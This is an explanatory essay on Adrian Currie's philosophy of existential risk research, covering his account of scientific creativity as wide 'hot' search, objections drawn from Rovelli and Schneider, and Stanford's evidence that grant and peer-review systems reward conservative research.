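# Adrian Currie on existential risk research as a science

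## Who Adrian Currie is and what he argues

Existential risk research is the study of threats that could wipe out humanity or end civilisation for good. Some are natural, like asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but researchers mostly worry about technologies such as nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, advanced genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. The subject is difficult because nobody has ever observed the event it concerns. Biologists, physicists, lawyers and philosophers all work on pieces of it, and they share no settled method.

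Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter, thinks this difficulty should change how universities, journals and funders treat the research. In an interview with CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, Currie said that a science of existential risk would have to be creative and speculative, and that scientists have little incentive to be either. His complaint is mainly about institutions, and it rests on a chain of claims, some philosophical and some measurable. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

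### From fossils to human extinction

According to the Fernando Gil International Prize's *2019 Winner* page, Currie took first degrees at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand and a doctorate at the Australian National University in 2014, then taught in Sydney and held a postdoctoral post in Calgary. In those years, before he turned to existential risk, he worked on geology, palaeontology and archaeology, which philosophers call the historical sciences. The puzzle is how geologists and palaeontologists have learned so much more about the deep past in the last twenty years, when the record they study is decaying and full of gaps and nobody can rerun an ice age to get more data.

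In his prize-winning book *Rock, Bone and Ruin*, Currie argues that researchers of the deep past succeed because they are opportunistic. He calls them "methodological omnivores" because they use whatever methods fit the case and combine many kinds of evidence.

Existential risk is a closely related subject, since evidence is scarce there too. Currie spent two years as a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation as part of a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. Near the end of the post, Currie told CRASSH that interdisciplinary work had been the main worry beforehand, because real engagement across disciplines is often extremely difficult, but that it had gone better than expected, given "the right organization and people". This is one person's impression of one centre, but it fits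 the view that how research is organised affects what researchers learn.

Currie then became a lecturer at Exeter and worked with the philosopher Marta Halina on another Templeton-funded project, about creativity in the sciences. Metacast's 2025 listing for the podcast *Why Knowing the Past Matters for the Future* gives Currie's post as Associate Professor at Exeter, and the author note to *The Science of Lost Worlds*, Currie's October 2026 book from University of Calgary Press, gives the same rank. (CSER's profile still lists Currie as "Lecturer".) Most of the later papers on PhilPeople are about the deep past, scientific method and aesthetics, so the writing on existential risk belongs largely to the Cambridge period. The new book returns to a related question by comparing knowledge of the past with knowledge of the future, and Currie argues that the peculiarity of the future severely limits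 what anyone can know about it.

### What counts as an existential risk

The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2013 version, an existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-born intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for a desirable future. Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct, if it survived in a wretched condition from which it could never recover. The definition also involves a value judgement, because somebody must decide which futures are desirable.

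In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), Currie starts by defining an existential risk as a threat to the existence of some thing, without specifying what kind of thing. A pedestrian takes a personal existential risk when crossing the road, and the human species takes one when it amasses nuclear weapons. Currie intends this definition to separate existential risks from catastrophic ones, which people rank by how many lives or how much money would be lost. For example, an eruption that buries the only town on an island is existential for the town but a small loss by world standards.

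Currie admits that the definition is idiosyncratic and that the field has not agreed on one, but he sees no pressing reason to insist on one. He argues that the things that could kill off humanity are varied, that different definitions help in different contexts, and that people need only be clear within a given discussion. He then focuses on the risks most researchers have in mind, which are human extinction (a "species-level threat") and the loss of crucial aspects of civilisation (a "culture-level threat"). A world that kept its cities but lost its long-term prospects would trouble Bostrom, but it falls outside Currie's focus unless those prospects count as a crucial aspect of civilisation.

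The looseness of Currie's definition seems not to matter for most of the argument, but it does mean that the definition alone implies nothing about how difficult the research is. Crossing the road counts as an existential risk under this definition, and insurers have excellent statistics on it. The argument also needs a description of the typical cases, which Currie calls "paradigm" existential risks. These are more or less unprecedented, large in scale, complex and improbable. Asteroids fit this description only in part, because past impacts left traces that geologists can count. The argument is strongest for threats from new technology, which have no such record.

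### Scientists as seekers of credit

For most of the history of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge, philosophers asked what an individual should believe given what they perceive. Social epistemology of science instead studies how the organisation of scientific communities affects what they come to know. A working scientist relies on other people's data, on journals and databases, and on a laboratory that somebody else funds. Currie thinks the lone researcher at a microscope is a poor starting point for understanding how science produces knowledge.

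Much recent work in the area uses tools from economics. It models the scientific community, with a few equations or a computer simulation, as a group of agents who respond to incentives and try to get as much credit as possible. Credit here means recognition by fellow scientists, whatever that recognition brings, and a better position in the field. The assumption need not be cynical, because even a researcher who cares only about the truth needs a post and a grant, and other scientists decide who gets them.

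A hypothetical case shows how the assumption is useful. Suppose a hundred laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease, and everybody thinks hypothesis A is somewhat more likely than hypothesis B. If each laboratory backs the likelier hypothesis, all hundred work on A, and nobody finds out whether B was right. Now suppose the laboratories want credit, and the first to find the answer gets all of it. The first laboratory to move from A to B goes from ninety-nine rivals to none, so a few will move. If a panel that favours A then starts awarding the grants, those laboratories will return to A. They want credit in both cases, but they choose differently because the rule for awarding it has changed.

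Models of this sort let philosophers test familiar advice about good science, such as that information should always flow freely. Currie uses their results but doesn't build any himself. He is wary of the label "economic", since some of the models come from evolutionary biology. More importantly, a simple model can show that a reward scheme would make a community cautious under stated conditions, but not whether real funding bodies work like that or whether caution is bad for the problem at hand.

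Currie uses the idea of an *epistemic situation*, which consists of the challenges an inquiry faces and the resources it has for meeting them. Biologists who study fruit fly development can repeat fine-grained experiments as often as they like. Researchers who test drugs on people cannot do anything so invasive, partly for ethical reasons, and rely on randomised trials. Such differences arise from the nature of the thing under study, the available technology, and what society permits. Advice that suits one inquiry may be useless for another, so Currie wants philosophers to describe the particular case in detail before they apply a general model to it.

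Currie used this concept to think about fossils before applying it to existential risk. A late 2015 profile by the Institute for Research in the Humanities in Bucharest, where Currie was then a visitor, already gives "the epistemic situation and status" of the historical sciences as the main focus of Currie's research.

The similar phrase "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who used it for the distinct ways in which fields make and certify knowledge. Currie does not use it in the 2018 paper. CSER described the Cambridge project as being about "the culture of science" and how it affects the capacity to understand, predict and mitigate improbable, high-impact events. In the paper, that culture consists mostly of incentives (who gets funded, published and hired), plus the tacit expectations that people absorb as they train.

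### The argument

Currie's paper went online on 18 September 2018, four days after the journal *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* had accepted it, and the journal volume is dated 2019. It belongs to a special issue of six papers on what Currie (2018), in *Creativity, conservativeness & the social epistemology of science*, the introduction to the issue, calls "promotion questions". These ask which features shape a scientific community, and which of them people might change in order to get the kind of knowledge they want. The paper answers for one field, in four steps:

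1. Creativity in science is wide search. A community is creative to the extent that it is likely to explore a broad range of possible answers.
2. Present-day science rewards narrow search.
3. Research on existential risk needs wide search.
4. So the incentives that govern this research should change.

Currie says that narrow search is not bad in itself and may be the best strategy in most cases. Existential risk is a clear example of a problem that needs a different strategy, though he does not claim it is the only one.

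The argument also depends on "wide search" meaning the same thing throughout, which a sceptic might dispute. Someone could agree that grant panels penalise long-shot hypotheses and that existential risk research needs many disciplines, but still deny that the panels penalise what the research needs, because bringing in a volcanologist is different from betting on an unlikely answer. Currie would have to reply that both spread a research community over more of the possible answers. He does assert this in the paper, but briefly.

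The four claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Currie's claim about creativity is a definition, supported by conceptual analysis. It adapts ideas from developmental psychology and artificial intelligence, with wide search as "hot" and narrow search as "cold", and Currie presents it as one useful sense of a word that has many. No experiment could refute the definition, but it could still be unsuited to its purpose. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, draws on remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli to question how far the account applies.

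Currie draws on history and sociology to support the empirical claim that science rewards narrow search. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had argued in 2015 that professional careers, peer-reviewed grants and very large laboratories have reduced scientists' freedom to challenge accepted theory. Currie extends this to a list of ten sources of conservatism, including journals that stick to the core of one discipline, the shortage of permanent jobs, and gossip. He calls the argument informal and the list speculative and surely incomplete. That seems right, since most of the entries describe mechanisms that ought to make scientists cautious. These mechanisms could be real but have small effects, and only measurement would show how large the effects are.

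To support the claim about what existential risk research needs, Currie first describes the problem researchers face. The events are unprecedented, the systems involved are too entangled to study piece by piece, there may be dangers nobody has thought of, and the work goes on in front of an excitable public. Currie then compares the field to palaeontology and archaeology, which also have little evidence and which, on Currie's account, do well by speculating and mixing methods. The description shows that the problem is hard, but not that wide search is the way to deal with it. Much of the argument for wide search has to come from the comparison, which Currie grants is imperfect.

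The recommendation adds a value judgement that few people will dispute, which is that human extinction would be bad, so even a little knowledge that might lower its probability is worth having. Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want from it, given its epistemic situation, and concludes that present-day science is badly adapted to existential risk. But this conclusion about science at large may not apply to the small field of existential risk research. Stanford's complaint is about state support through peer-reviewed proposals, whereas a charitable foundation paid for Currie's post at Cambridge. If much of the field depends on philanthropic money, its incentives may differ from those of, say, molecular biology, and the general history would be a poor guide to them.

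Even if the diagnosis is right, a funder could not tell from it which rule to change. Currie says this question is, for the moment, "above my paygrade", and hopes simulations, case studies and trials of new funding schemes will help to answer it. The trials would put individual scientists' livelihoods at risk, and Currie thinks whoever runs them should provide safety nets for participants.

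## Currie's definition of scientific creativity, and an objection to it

Currie took the distinction between hot and cold search from developmental psychology. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain why human childhood lasts so long. Children need years of care, and they are worse than adults at controlling their attention and holding things in mind. But the psychologists suggest that children are better than adults at taking up explanations that an experienced person would find unlikely.

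### Blickets and dolls

Their first experiment used a machine that lights up and plays music when somebody puts the right blocks on it. The experimenters told participants that "blicketness" makes the machine go. Adults usually assume an "or" rule, under which each block either works the machine by itself or does nothing, but the machine can also need two blickets at once (an "and" rule). Some participants watched a demonstration of the "or" rule, some watched one of the "and" rule, and some watched none. Everyone then saw new blocks on the machine, in a pattern that either rule could explain, and said which were blickets. Participants should call block D a blicket if they had learned the "and" rule, but not if they still believed the "or" rule.

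After the "and" demonstration, 92% of four-year-olds called D a blicket, compared with 56% of children aged six and seven, 60% of those aged nine to eleven, 28% of those aged twelve to fourteen, and 25% of adults. Participants also had to start the machine themselves, and the adolescents and adults were again more likely to use a single block, so they had concluded that one block was enough and had not just understood the word "blicket" differently. Gopnik and colleagues tested 266 children and adolescents, and took the results for four-year-olds and adults from an earlier experiment that used the same method.

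The second experiment was about people's behaviour. Participants saw two dolls play, or refuse to play, on two risky-looking toys, and then explained the dolls' behaviour. Western adults tend to explain actions by character even when the circumstances are plainly responsible. In an older study, an experimenter told half of a group to write an essay supporting Fidel Castro and the other half to write one against him, and people still judged the first half to be more left-wing. So in the doll experiment, the unlikely hypothesis was that the situation explained the behaviour. When the evidence favoured this hypothesis, adolescents of twelve to fourteen accepted it more often than six-year-olds or adults did. The adolescents had no prior leaning towards it, since without evidence they scored 0.24 for situational explanations on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.93 for four-year-olds.

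Flexibility therefore does not simply fall with age, and later research is also mixed. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes the evidence about willingness to switch strategies as pointing "in conflicting directions", although children explore alternatives more than adults across a range of tasks. According to *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, children seem more flexible when they have no prior knowledge or explicit rules to follow. For example, children aged seven to eleven who had watched somebody open a puzzle box came up with fewer new ways of opening it. Currie can accept these findings because he relies on the distinction between two kinds of search, not on a theory of childhood.

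### Exploring, exploiting and temperature

The distinction comes from computer science. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, has to divide its time between *exploration*, gathering information about what its actions would do, and *exploitation*, taking whichever action seems likely to bring the most reward. If it only exploits, it may settle on a mediocre action because it never tried the better one, and if it only explores, it never uses what it has learned.

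Someone looking for an explanation faces the same trade-off, because nobody can examine every hypothesis. In a narrow search, the learner makes only small changes to the current hypothesis, and only when the evidence is strong. This quickly gives an answer that is good enough to act on, but it can miss a better one that is very different. In a broad search, the learner needs little evidence to abandon the current hypothesis and tries ones unlike it, which wastes time if the first hypothesis was already good.

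Computer scientists borrow from physics and call these low-temperature and high-temperature searches. One of the best ways to combine them is *simulated annealing*, in which the search starts hot and gradually cools, as a smith heats and then cools metal to strengthen it. Gopnik and colleagues propose that childhood and adolescence are evolution's version of simulated annealing. Gopnik's *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) restates the idea and relates it to play and the love of novelty in young animals.

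A learner may search broadly for either of two reasons. She may have a "flat" prior, meaning that the hypotheses all seem about equally likely to her, or she may have firm opinions and search widely despite them. Gopnik and colleagues separate these possibilities, and think the adolescents in the doll experiment show that the loss of flexibility is not due only to accumulating knowledge.

### A definition for one researcher and another for a community

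Currie applies the metaphor to science by treating a scientist as a molecule and a research community as a collection of them. A hot molecule moves in erratic bounds, and a cold one moves slowly. He explains priors with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people guess 9 next, but nothing in the sequence requires it. As the philosopher John Norton points out, these could also be the first digits in the decimal expansion of 359/2645, where the next digit is 2. Someone who guesses 9 is searching cold. A hot searcher gives less weight to expectations and tries things that are new to her or that have failed before.

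Currie then defines an agent's creativity as proportional to how likely the agent is to attempt "a distant solution", where the agent's own priors determine the distance. A population is creative in proportion to how likely its members are to "explore a wide solution-space". A population's creativity need not match that of its members, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, A to E, and a researcher, Maria, gives them priors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 and 0. Maria is a cold searcher who chooses what to try in proportion to her priors, so she tries one of the unlikely options, C or D, one time in ten. Tom has the same priors but searches hot. He chooses evenly among the four options he thinks have any chance, so he tries C or D half the time. A researcher between these two, who chose in proportion to the square roots of the priors, would try C or D about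 24% of the time.

Suppose Maria gains a colleague, Ines, whose first four priors are Maria's in reverse order: 0.02, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60. Ines is exactly as cautious as Maria and spends nine in ten of her attempts on her two favourites. Because her favourites are C and D, half of the pair's attempts go to C or D, the same share as Tom's.

| Option | Maria's prior | Ines's prior | Tom's attempts | Maria and Ines's attempts |
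|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 25% | 31% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 25% | 19% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 25% | 19% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.60 | 25% | 31% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Their disagreement makes it much more likely that one of them will try D. If Ines shared Maria's priors, and each made ten independent attempts, there would be a 67% chance that neither tried D. With the reversed priors, the chance is less than one in ten thousand. Neither researcher is creative by the definition for agents, but together they cover every option that either takes seriously.

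Currie adds that cautious people who use different methods of searching could also make up a creative community. A group of bold, "hot" searchers might fail to do so if they lost track of what they had already tried, because their leaps might not add up to any knowledge for the group.

Most of Currie's argument depends on his definition of creativity for communities, because it lets him count both hiring a volcanologist and betting on an unlikely answer as wide search. A funder could get wide search by recruiting people who disagree, without asking anyone to work on an idea they think is hopeless.

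Currie's definition also gives no measure of how wide a group's search is, and without one it would be hard to test whether a real field had become more creative. Maria's priors determine which solutions are distant for her, but she and Ines have no priors in common, so their priors don't determine how wide their joint search is. Counting the options they try works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one option. If A came in twenty variants, a team that tried all twenty could look very broad or very narrow, depending on whether each variant counted as a separate option.

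The psychology supports the definition for agents less than the shared vocabulary suggests. Gopnik and colleagues measured how readily people accept an unusual hypothesis after seeing evidence for it, whereas Currie is interested in who will try an unusual solution to begin with. Also, the "and" rule may be a distant solution only by an adult's priors. A four-year-old with no particular expectations about machines isn't making a leap when she accepts it.

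Currie distinguishes creative search from exhaustive search. A cold searcher works slowly outwards, while a hot one leaps about and fills in the gaps later, so either may eventually try everything. They differ in the order in which they try things, which presumably matters if a community has limited time. Currie also denies that hot search is always riskier. It often takes more resources, but a community that has no idea where the good solutions are may lose as much by searching nearby as by leaping about.

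### The base of the dinosaur tree

Currie takes an example from palaeontology. For more than a century, specialists divided dinosaurs into the Ornithischia, or "bird-hipped", and the Saurischia, or "lizard-hipped". They thought the two groups had separated in the middle or late Triassic, and they classified early dinosaurs by their hips. The division also shaped the questions they asked about how dinosaurs had evolved and spread.

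In 2017 Matthew Baron and colleagues re-analysed a wide range of anatomical features and got a family tree with a different basic division, which grouped the mostly meat-eating theropods, such as *Tyrannosaurus*, with the bird-hipped plant-eaters. Max Langer and colleagues replied with an analysis that recovered the traditional tree. Baron's team answered that this result had very weak support and could not statistically rule out their own tree. Currie accepts that answer, though it comes from one side of the dispute, but his argument doesn't depend on the new tree being right. In his terms the field has become hotter because the base of the tree is now "up for grabs", so palaeontologists can pursue hypotheses about early dinosaurs that the old division excluded.

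The example supports the community definition well, because the range of hypotheses under study widened. It is less clear that anyone searched hot in order to widen it. Baron's team re-examined a large body of anatomical evidence, and their result made specialists less sure of the old division. In terms of the invented example, this looks more like Maria's priors becoming flatter than like Maria turning into Tom. If so, patient, thorough testing of the accepted view may sometimes make a science more creative, and it need not involve any leaps.

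### Chaos, ingenuity and original nonsense

Currie concedes that the definition doesn't distinguish creative search from chaotic search. A computer that produced hypotheses at random would count as very creative under it. He suggests that considering how researchers update their priors might help, but doesn't develop the idea.

He also concedes that the definition leaves out ingenuity. A mechanic with a well-trained sense of what will work in outlandish situations might get a strange engine running with a piece of wire. Because she has good reason to expect this to work, the solution is close by her own priors, so the definition counts her search as cold. The definition also leaves out the creativity involved in cold search, which probably makes up a good deal of excellent science.

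Philosophers usually require creative things to be both new and valuable, which Sánchez-Dorado describes as the standard view in *Novel & worthy*, but Currie's definition doesn't require value. Kieran (2018), in *Creativity as an Epistemic Virtue*, connects the value requirement with Kant's thought that original nonsense is not enough. For example, an essay may be unlike any other only because it is trivial and incoherent. Kieran names Alison Hills and Alexander Bird as dissenters from the standard view. Leaving value out suits Currie's purpose because funders have to choose between projects before anybody knows which will produce something valuable.

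But if creativity can produce nonsense, one needs a separate reason to want more of it. In *The tension between creativity and truth*, Bird hypothesises that the structure of science overvalues creativity at the expense of truth. He cites the replication crisis, in which scientists repeated many published experiments and failed to get the same results. This is nearly the opposite of Currie's diagnosis. Both could be right, because journals may reward surprising results while grant panels reward familiar questions and methods. A psychologist, for example, can get a surprising result from a standard experiment.

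In the introduction to the special issue, Currie discusses the notions of creativity behind its papers. In the paper on existential risk, he places his own notion closest to what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls "exploratory creativity", which means finding new things within an existing space of ideas. He thinks it clashes most directly with the philosopher Berys Gaut's view that creativity ought to be a property of agents. Maria and Ines illustrate the clash because they form a creative community with no creative member. Boden also describes "transformational" creativity, which changes the space of ideas itself, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. Currie's account does little to explain this kind of creativity, and the most serious objection to his account begins with that limitation.

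### Guesswork in physics

In a paper on creativity published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2021, the philosopher Mike Schneider bases the objection on Carlo Rovelli's remarks about physics.

In *Physics Needs Philosophy. Philosophy Needs Physics*, Rovelli (2018) complains that theoretical physics has been relatively sterile for decades, and partly blames the wrong lessons physicists have drawn from the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation. Kuhn emphasised revolutions, in which scientists replace their basic concepts. According to Rovelli, physicists now treat any unrefuted idea as worth developing, and assume that past knowledge is no guide because the next revolution may overturn it. He calls this the "why not?" ideology, and thinks it has produced mountains of useless theory and many useless experiments.

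Rovelli argues that arbitrary jumps have never been an effective way to do science, because there are far too many possibilities for anyone to hit on a good one by chance. People are also less imaginative than they think, and their attempts to speculate widely mostly produce "rearrangements of old tunes". He thinks the radical ideas that worked were almost forced on their discoverers, sometimes by data. Kepler used an ellipse to approximate the older system of circles for the orbit of Mars, and was astonished when the approximation worked better than his model. Other radical ideas came from contradictions and unexplained coincidences inside successful theories. Einstein kept Galileo's principle that velocity is relative when others were ready to give it up because of Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism. Rovelli calls this an insightful "conservatism".

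These examples are all famous successes, and a successful idea easily looks inevitable afterwards. To show that guesswork never works, Rovelli would also have to look at lucky guesses and at careful, conservative programmes that led nowhere. He works on quantum gravity, so he has a stake in which ideas other physicists pursue. His complaint is still awkward for Currie, because physicists who regard all untested ideas as equally promising behave much like Tom, who picks evenly among the options. If Rovelli describes them correctly, fundamental physics is already a hot field by Currie's definition, but has made little progress as a result.

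A defender of Currie could say that the physicists only think they are searching widely. If they are rearranging old tunes, they are searching a small region thoroughly, which makes them cold. This seems fair, but more heat seems unlikely to get them out of that region. In the invented example, option E has a prior of zero. Maria never tries it, and neither does Tom, who chooses only among the options he thinks have some chance. Nor does the researcher who uses square roots, because the square root of zero is zero. A real researcher may have no prior for an option like E at all, because the concepts needed to state it don't exist yet. If the solution to a field's problem is like E, the field may gain nothing from bolder leaps.

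Currie's definition for agents could still be right despite this objection, since a solution with a prior of zero is as distant as a solution can be, and anyone who did attempt it would count as very creative. The objection applies to how Currie expects people to reach such solutions. He equates creativity with hot search, which means paying less attention to one's priors, but this doesn't add any options to the list. If Rovelli is right about Kepler and Einstein, new options come from close work on existing data and theories, which looks like cold search. In that case, a reform that rewarded leaps at the expense of patient work could make a field less likely to find a new concept. Schneider concludes that the relationship between creativity, conservatism and the health of inquiry is not yet well understood.

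Currie seems not to have replied to Schneider in print, although he continued to work on related subjects. He and Anton Killin edited a collection on creativity, in which Sánchez-Dorado's article appeared in September 2020. Submissions were due by 30 November 2019, a year before Schneider posted the preprint, according to the call for papers in the European Philosophy of Science Association's *Creativity in Art, Science, and Mind*. In a later paper, Currie gives an account of speculation and how it contributes to the success of science.

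The best reply probably relies on the definition for communities. E is out of reach for Maria and Ines, but a third researcher from another field may have the concepts to state it, and may even think it fairly likely. If she joins them, the community can search E even though nobody has become bolder. This works only if somebody already has the idea. The reply suggests that recruiting people with different backgrounds is a safer recommendation than encouraging everyone to take long shots. Currie's paper recommends both under the name of creativity.

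Schneider does not present the objection as a refutation of Currie's argument about existential risk, and there are reasons to think that existential risk research differs from physics. Rovelli's way of finding new ideas needs either a lot of new data or a successful theory with contradictions to work through. Physics has such theories, but researchers who study unprecedented threats have neither these nor much data, so they can't wait for a new idea to be forced on them as the ellipse was forced on Kepler. Many of their questions, such as how a solar storm would affect food supplies, may also have answers that somebody can already state, and a wider search could well help with these. The objection is more troubling for dangers that nobody has yet conceived of, because they are options like E, and Currie counts them among the reasons why the field needs hot search.

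## Evidence that science rewards safe research, and trials of remedies

Kyle Stanford's argument that science has grown more conservative came out of a debate about the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious theories that were radically different from their own but reasonably well supported by the evidence they already had. He infers that today's best theories probably have unconceived rivals too. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that scientific communities are now larger and better connected, so they may overlook less even if individual scientists are no more imaginative. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) answers that the biggest changes in the organisation of science have had the opposite effect.

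### How scientists came to depend on their peers

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, few people earned a living from research. Clergymen, doctors and men with private incomes studied nature in their own time, and universities paid professors to teach. Some researchers had royal or aristocratic patrons, but few patrons knew enough to dictate a method or a theory, and different patrons set different conditions. Once science became a profession, a scientist's salary depended on whether colleagues thought the work sound and interesting. The new professionals set themselves apart from amateurs partly by restricting which questions and answers counted as scientific.

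After the Second World War, governments began paying for academic research through grants, which panels of scientists award to specific proposals. Stanford considers this unprecedented. A professional scientist in 1900 had to produce results that colleagues respected but could get them in any way, whereas a scientist who needs a grant must persuade a panel before starting. The physicist Richard Muller complained in 1980 that American agencies expected applicants to outline the discoveries they were going to make. In a survey of applicants to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), reported in 1989, two-thirds agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research.

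Many scientists get around this by spending part of one grant on an idea that has no funding yet, or by applying for money for work already under way and using it to start the next project. Stanford replies that this pushes unorthodox work into the gaps between main projects. A researcher who will soon need another grant can't spend much on something no panel would support.

According to the historian Melinda Baldwin (2018), journals and funding bodies treated outside referees' reports as optional well into the twentieth century, and the idea that scientific legitimacy requires refereeing seems to have arisen in the United States during the Cold War. In the 1970s critics attacked public spending on science, and scientists wanted to answer them without losing influence over funding decisions. If peer review became central only then, its effects are harder to separate from those of "big science",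 which was expanding at the same time.

Stanford uses "big science" to mean large projects and laboratories in which a senior scientist, the principal investigator, raises the money for everyone else. If she proposes something radical and the funding panel rejects it, her students and junior colleagues may lose their jobs. They work on her programme and learn to write proposals that panels will accept. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the median age at which researchers with doctorates first led a research grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 won more than half of the NIH's competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. In a 2013 survey at a Texas cancer centre, 31.4% of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their data didn't support it.

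These changes certainly happened, but their effect on ideas is harder to establish. The NIH figures show that young scientists wait longer for independence. This is evidence of a narrower science only if Thomas Kuhn was right that radical change depends on the young and on newcomers to a field. Scientists' complaints are weak evidence, because people who fail to get scarce money will complain about any system. Stanford admits this and gives more weight to what the officials who ran the agencies said. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the NIH, said in 2009 that the system was very good at ruling out bad research but probably discouraged funding for transformative work.

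Stanford also cites two experiments. In 1977 Michael Mahoney found that referees rated a manuscript higher, even on its methods, when its theoretical perspective matched their own. In 2000 Resch and colleagues sent reviewers fictitious medical studies with equally strong evidence, and the reviewers rated those supporting conventional treatments higher than those supporting unorthodox ones. This is how a cold searcher behaves, since her prior beliefs determine how much evidence she demands. It need not be prejudice, because a reviewer may have good reason to doubt a surprising result. Both experiments tested how reviewers judge papers, but Stanford's argument is mainly about grants.

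Currie concedes that modern scientific communities are almost certainly better than earlier ones at testing and applying theories. He also concedes that nobody knows exactly how to weigh their growing size and diversity against the pressures he describes. His conclusion is a judgement about the balance of the evidence.

Stanford's conclusion also differs from the one Currie needs. Stanford thinks scientists have too little freedom to look for replacements for fundamental theories. Existential risk researchers seldom need a new theory of matter or of life, and a community could be conservative about theories but still welcome unusual questions and combinations of subjects. But this difference lets Currie avoid a dispute about scientific realism, the view that important parts of the best current theories are at least approximately true. Stanford says the need for radical alternatives is less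 pressing if realists are right, and Dellsén considers whether realists should therefore be content with conservatism in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* Someone who fully trusts current biology can still think that too few people study how a pandemic might end civilisation.

### Currie's ten sources of conservatism

Currie supplements Stanford's history with a list of the pressures on scientists today and a mechanism for each. His support for these claims varies a good deal.

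| Source of conservatism | Mechanism | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review of grants and papers | Scientists succeed by pleasing their peers, and funding and publication slow down | Stanford's history |
| Centralised funding | Funders tend towards large, safe projects | Stanford's history |
| Explicit success criteria for grants | Exploratory research is difficult to sell | Stanford's history and Currie's earlier book |
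| Uniform publishing standards | Only some results appear in print, so scientists do research likely to produce them | Criticism of statistical thresholds |
| Crowded job market | Scientists look for the safest research directions | A survey and employment figures |
| Focus on disciplines | Interdisciplinary work harms careers, especially early ones | A study of interdisciplinary research, and reasoning about journals and departments |
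| Training | Students absorb a tacit consensus | Kuhn's account of scientific education |
| Informal gatekeeping, such as gossip | Scientists fear for their reputations | A philosopher's argument |
| Differences between laboratories | Cautious strategies may pass more easily from one laboratory to the next | A formal model |
| The public eye | The public may overreact or lose faith in the science | Discussion of existential risk |

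As evidence about the job market, Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature*, which reported that three-quarters of more than five thousand early-career scientists intended to pursue careers in science, although only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post. Many scientists work outside universities, so the odds of a career in science are better than this comparison suggests. Bad odds also may not make people cautious. Candidates with the same safe publications are hard to tell apart, so one of them might gain by doing something unusual. Currie himself notes that a model by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor gives a reason not to assume too quickly that competition favours conservatism.

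Scientists can anticipate journals' publishing standards and choose questions that are likely to give a publishable answer. Many journals accept a result only if its p-value is below a fixed threshold, which means that data so extreme would rarely occur if there were no real effect. They are also reluctant to print negative results. These standards seem to be an obstacle to research on existential risk, since a question about an unprecedented catastrophe will seldom yield a p-value.

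Disciplinary boundaries probably matter even more in existential risk research, which draws on so many disciplines. The best-regarded journals mostly publish work on the core problems of one subject, and university departments tend to encourage work on the same problems. A volcanologist who spends two years learning to work with an economist may therefore end up with a paper in a journal that neither department values. Training also makes such work harder, because students learn which questions are interesting and which answers are respectable. These lessons become part of what the sociologist Jacob Foster and colleagues call "habitus", a scientist's acquired tastes and expectations. Currie grants that a shared outlook helps a community communicate and gives it a common purpose.

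Currie uses the philosopher Huw Price's idea of a *reputation trap* to explain informal gatekeeping. A respectable scientist can lose her reputation merely by considering a radical idea with an open mind. Colleagues who see her as a maverick may stop inviting her to conferences, and reviewers may become suspicious of her papers and proposals. The trap can presumably sustain itself, because if everyone with a reputation to lose stays away, the idea's remaining defenders will mostly be people of low standing, which will look like a further reason to ignore it. Changing how panels award grants would do little about this, because the scientists who stay away would never apply.

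People who warn about dangerous technology can face a similar problem. According to Currie, newcomers and money can quickly leave a field once it begins to look illegitimate, so a scientist who points out a danger in her own field risks driving both away. This point connects the general complaint about science to existential risk more directly than most of the others on the list.

Currie also discusses the *Matthew effect*, though he leaves it out of the table. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term in 1968 for the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Currie thinks this holds back young researchers, little-known laboratories and scientists in poorer countries, who would otherwise make the community more diverse. The effect narrows the range of research only if those people would do different research from eminent scientists. It might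 even help in some cases, because a famous scientist has less to lose by failing.

Some entries need more explanation than Currie gives. Slow peer review, for example, delays bold and cautious papers alike. Public overreaction is a danger, but it would make scientists conservative only if they responded by keeping speculative ideas to themselves. Currie says his overall argument is very general and has exceptions, "some rather glaring". He also asks, without answering, whether prizes such as the Nobels encourage riskier strategies.

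### Whether reviewers mark down novel work

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested the premise directly in an experiment published in 2016, which compared the novelty of proposals with the scores reviewers gave them. An independent librarian assigned standard keywords to the proposals, and the researchers measured novelty by how little those keywords overlapped with the keywords of known work in the area. In *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018), Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, takes the experiment to show a bias against novelty. Reviewers' scores for unfamiliar proposals were about as consistent as their other scores, so the problem was not just that they found such proposals hard to judge.

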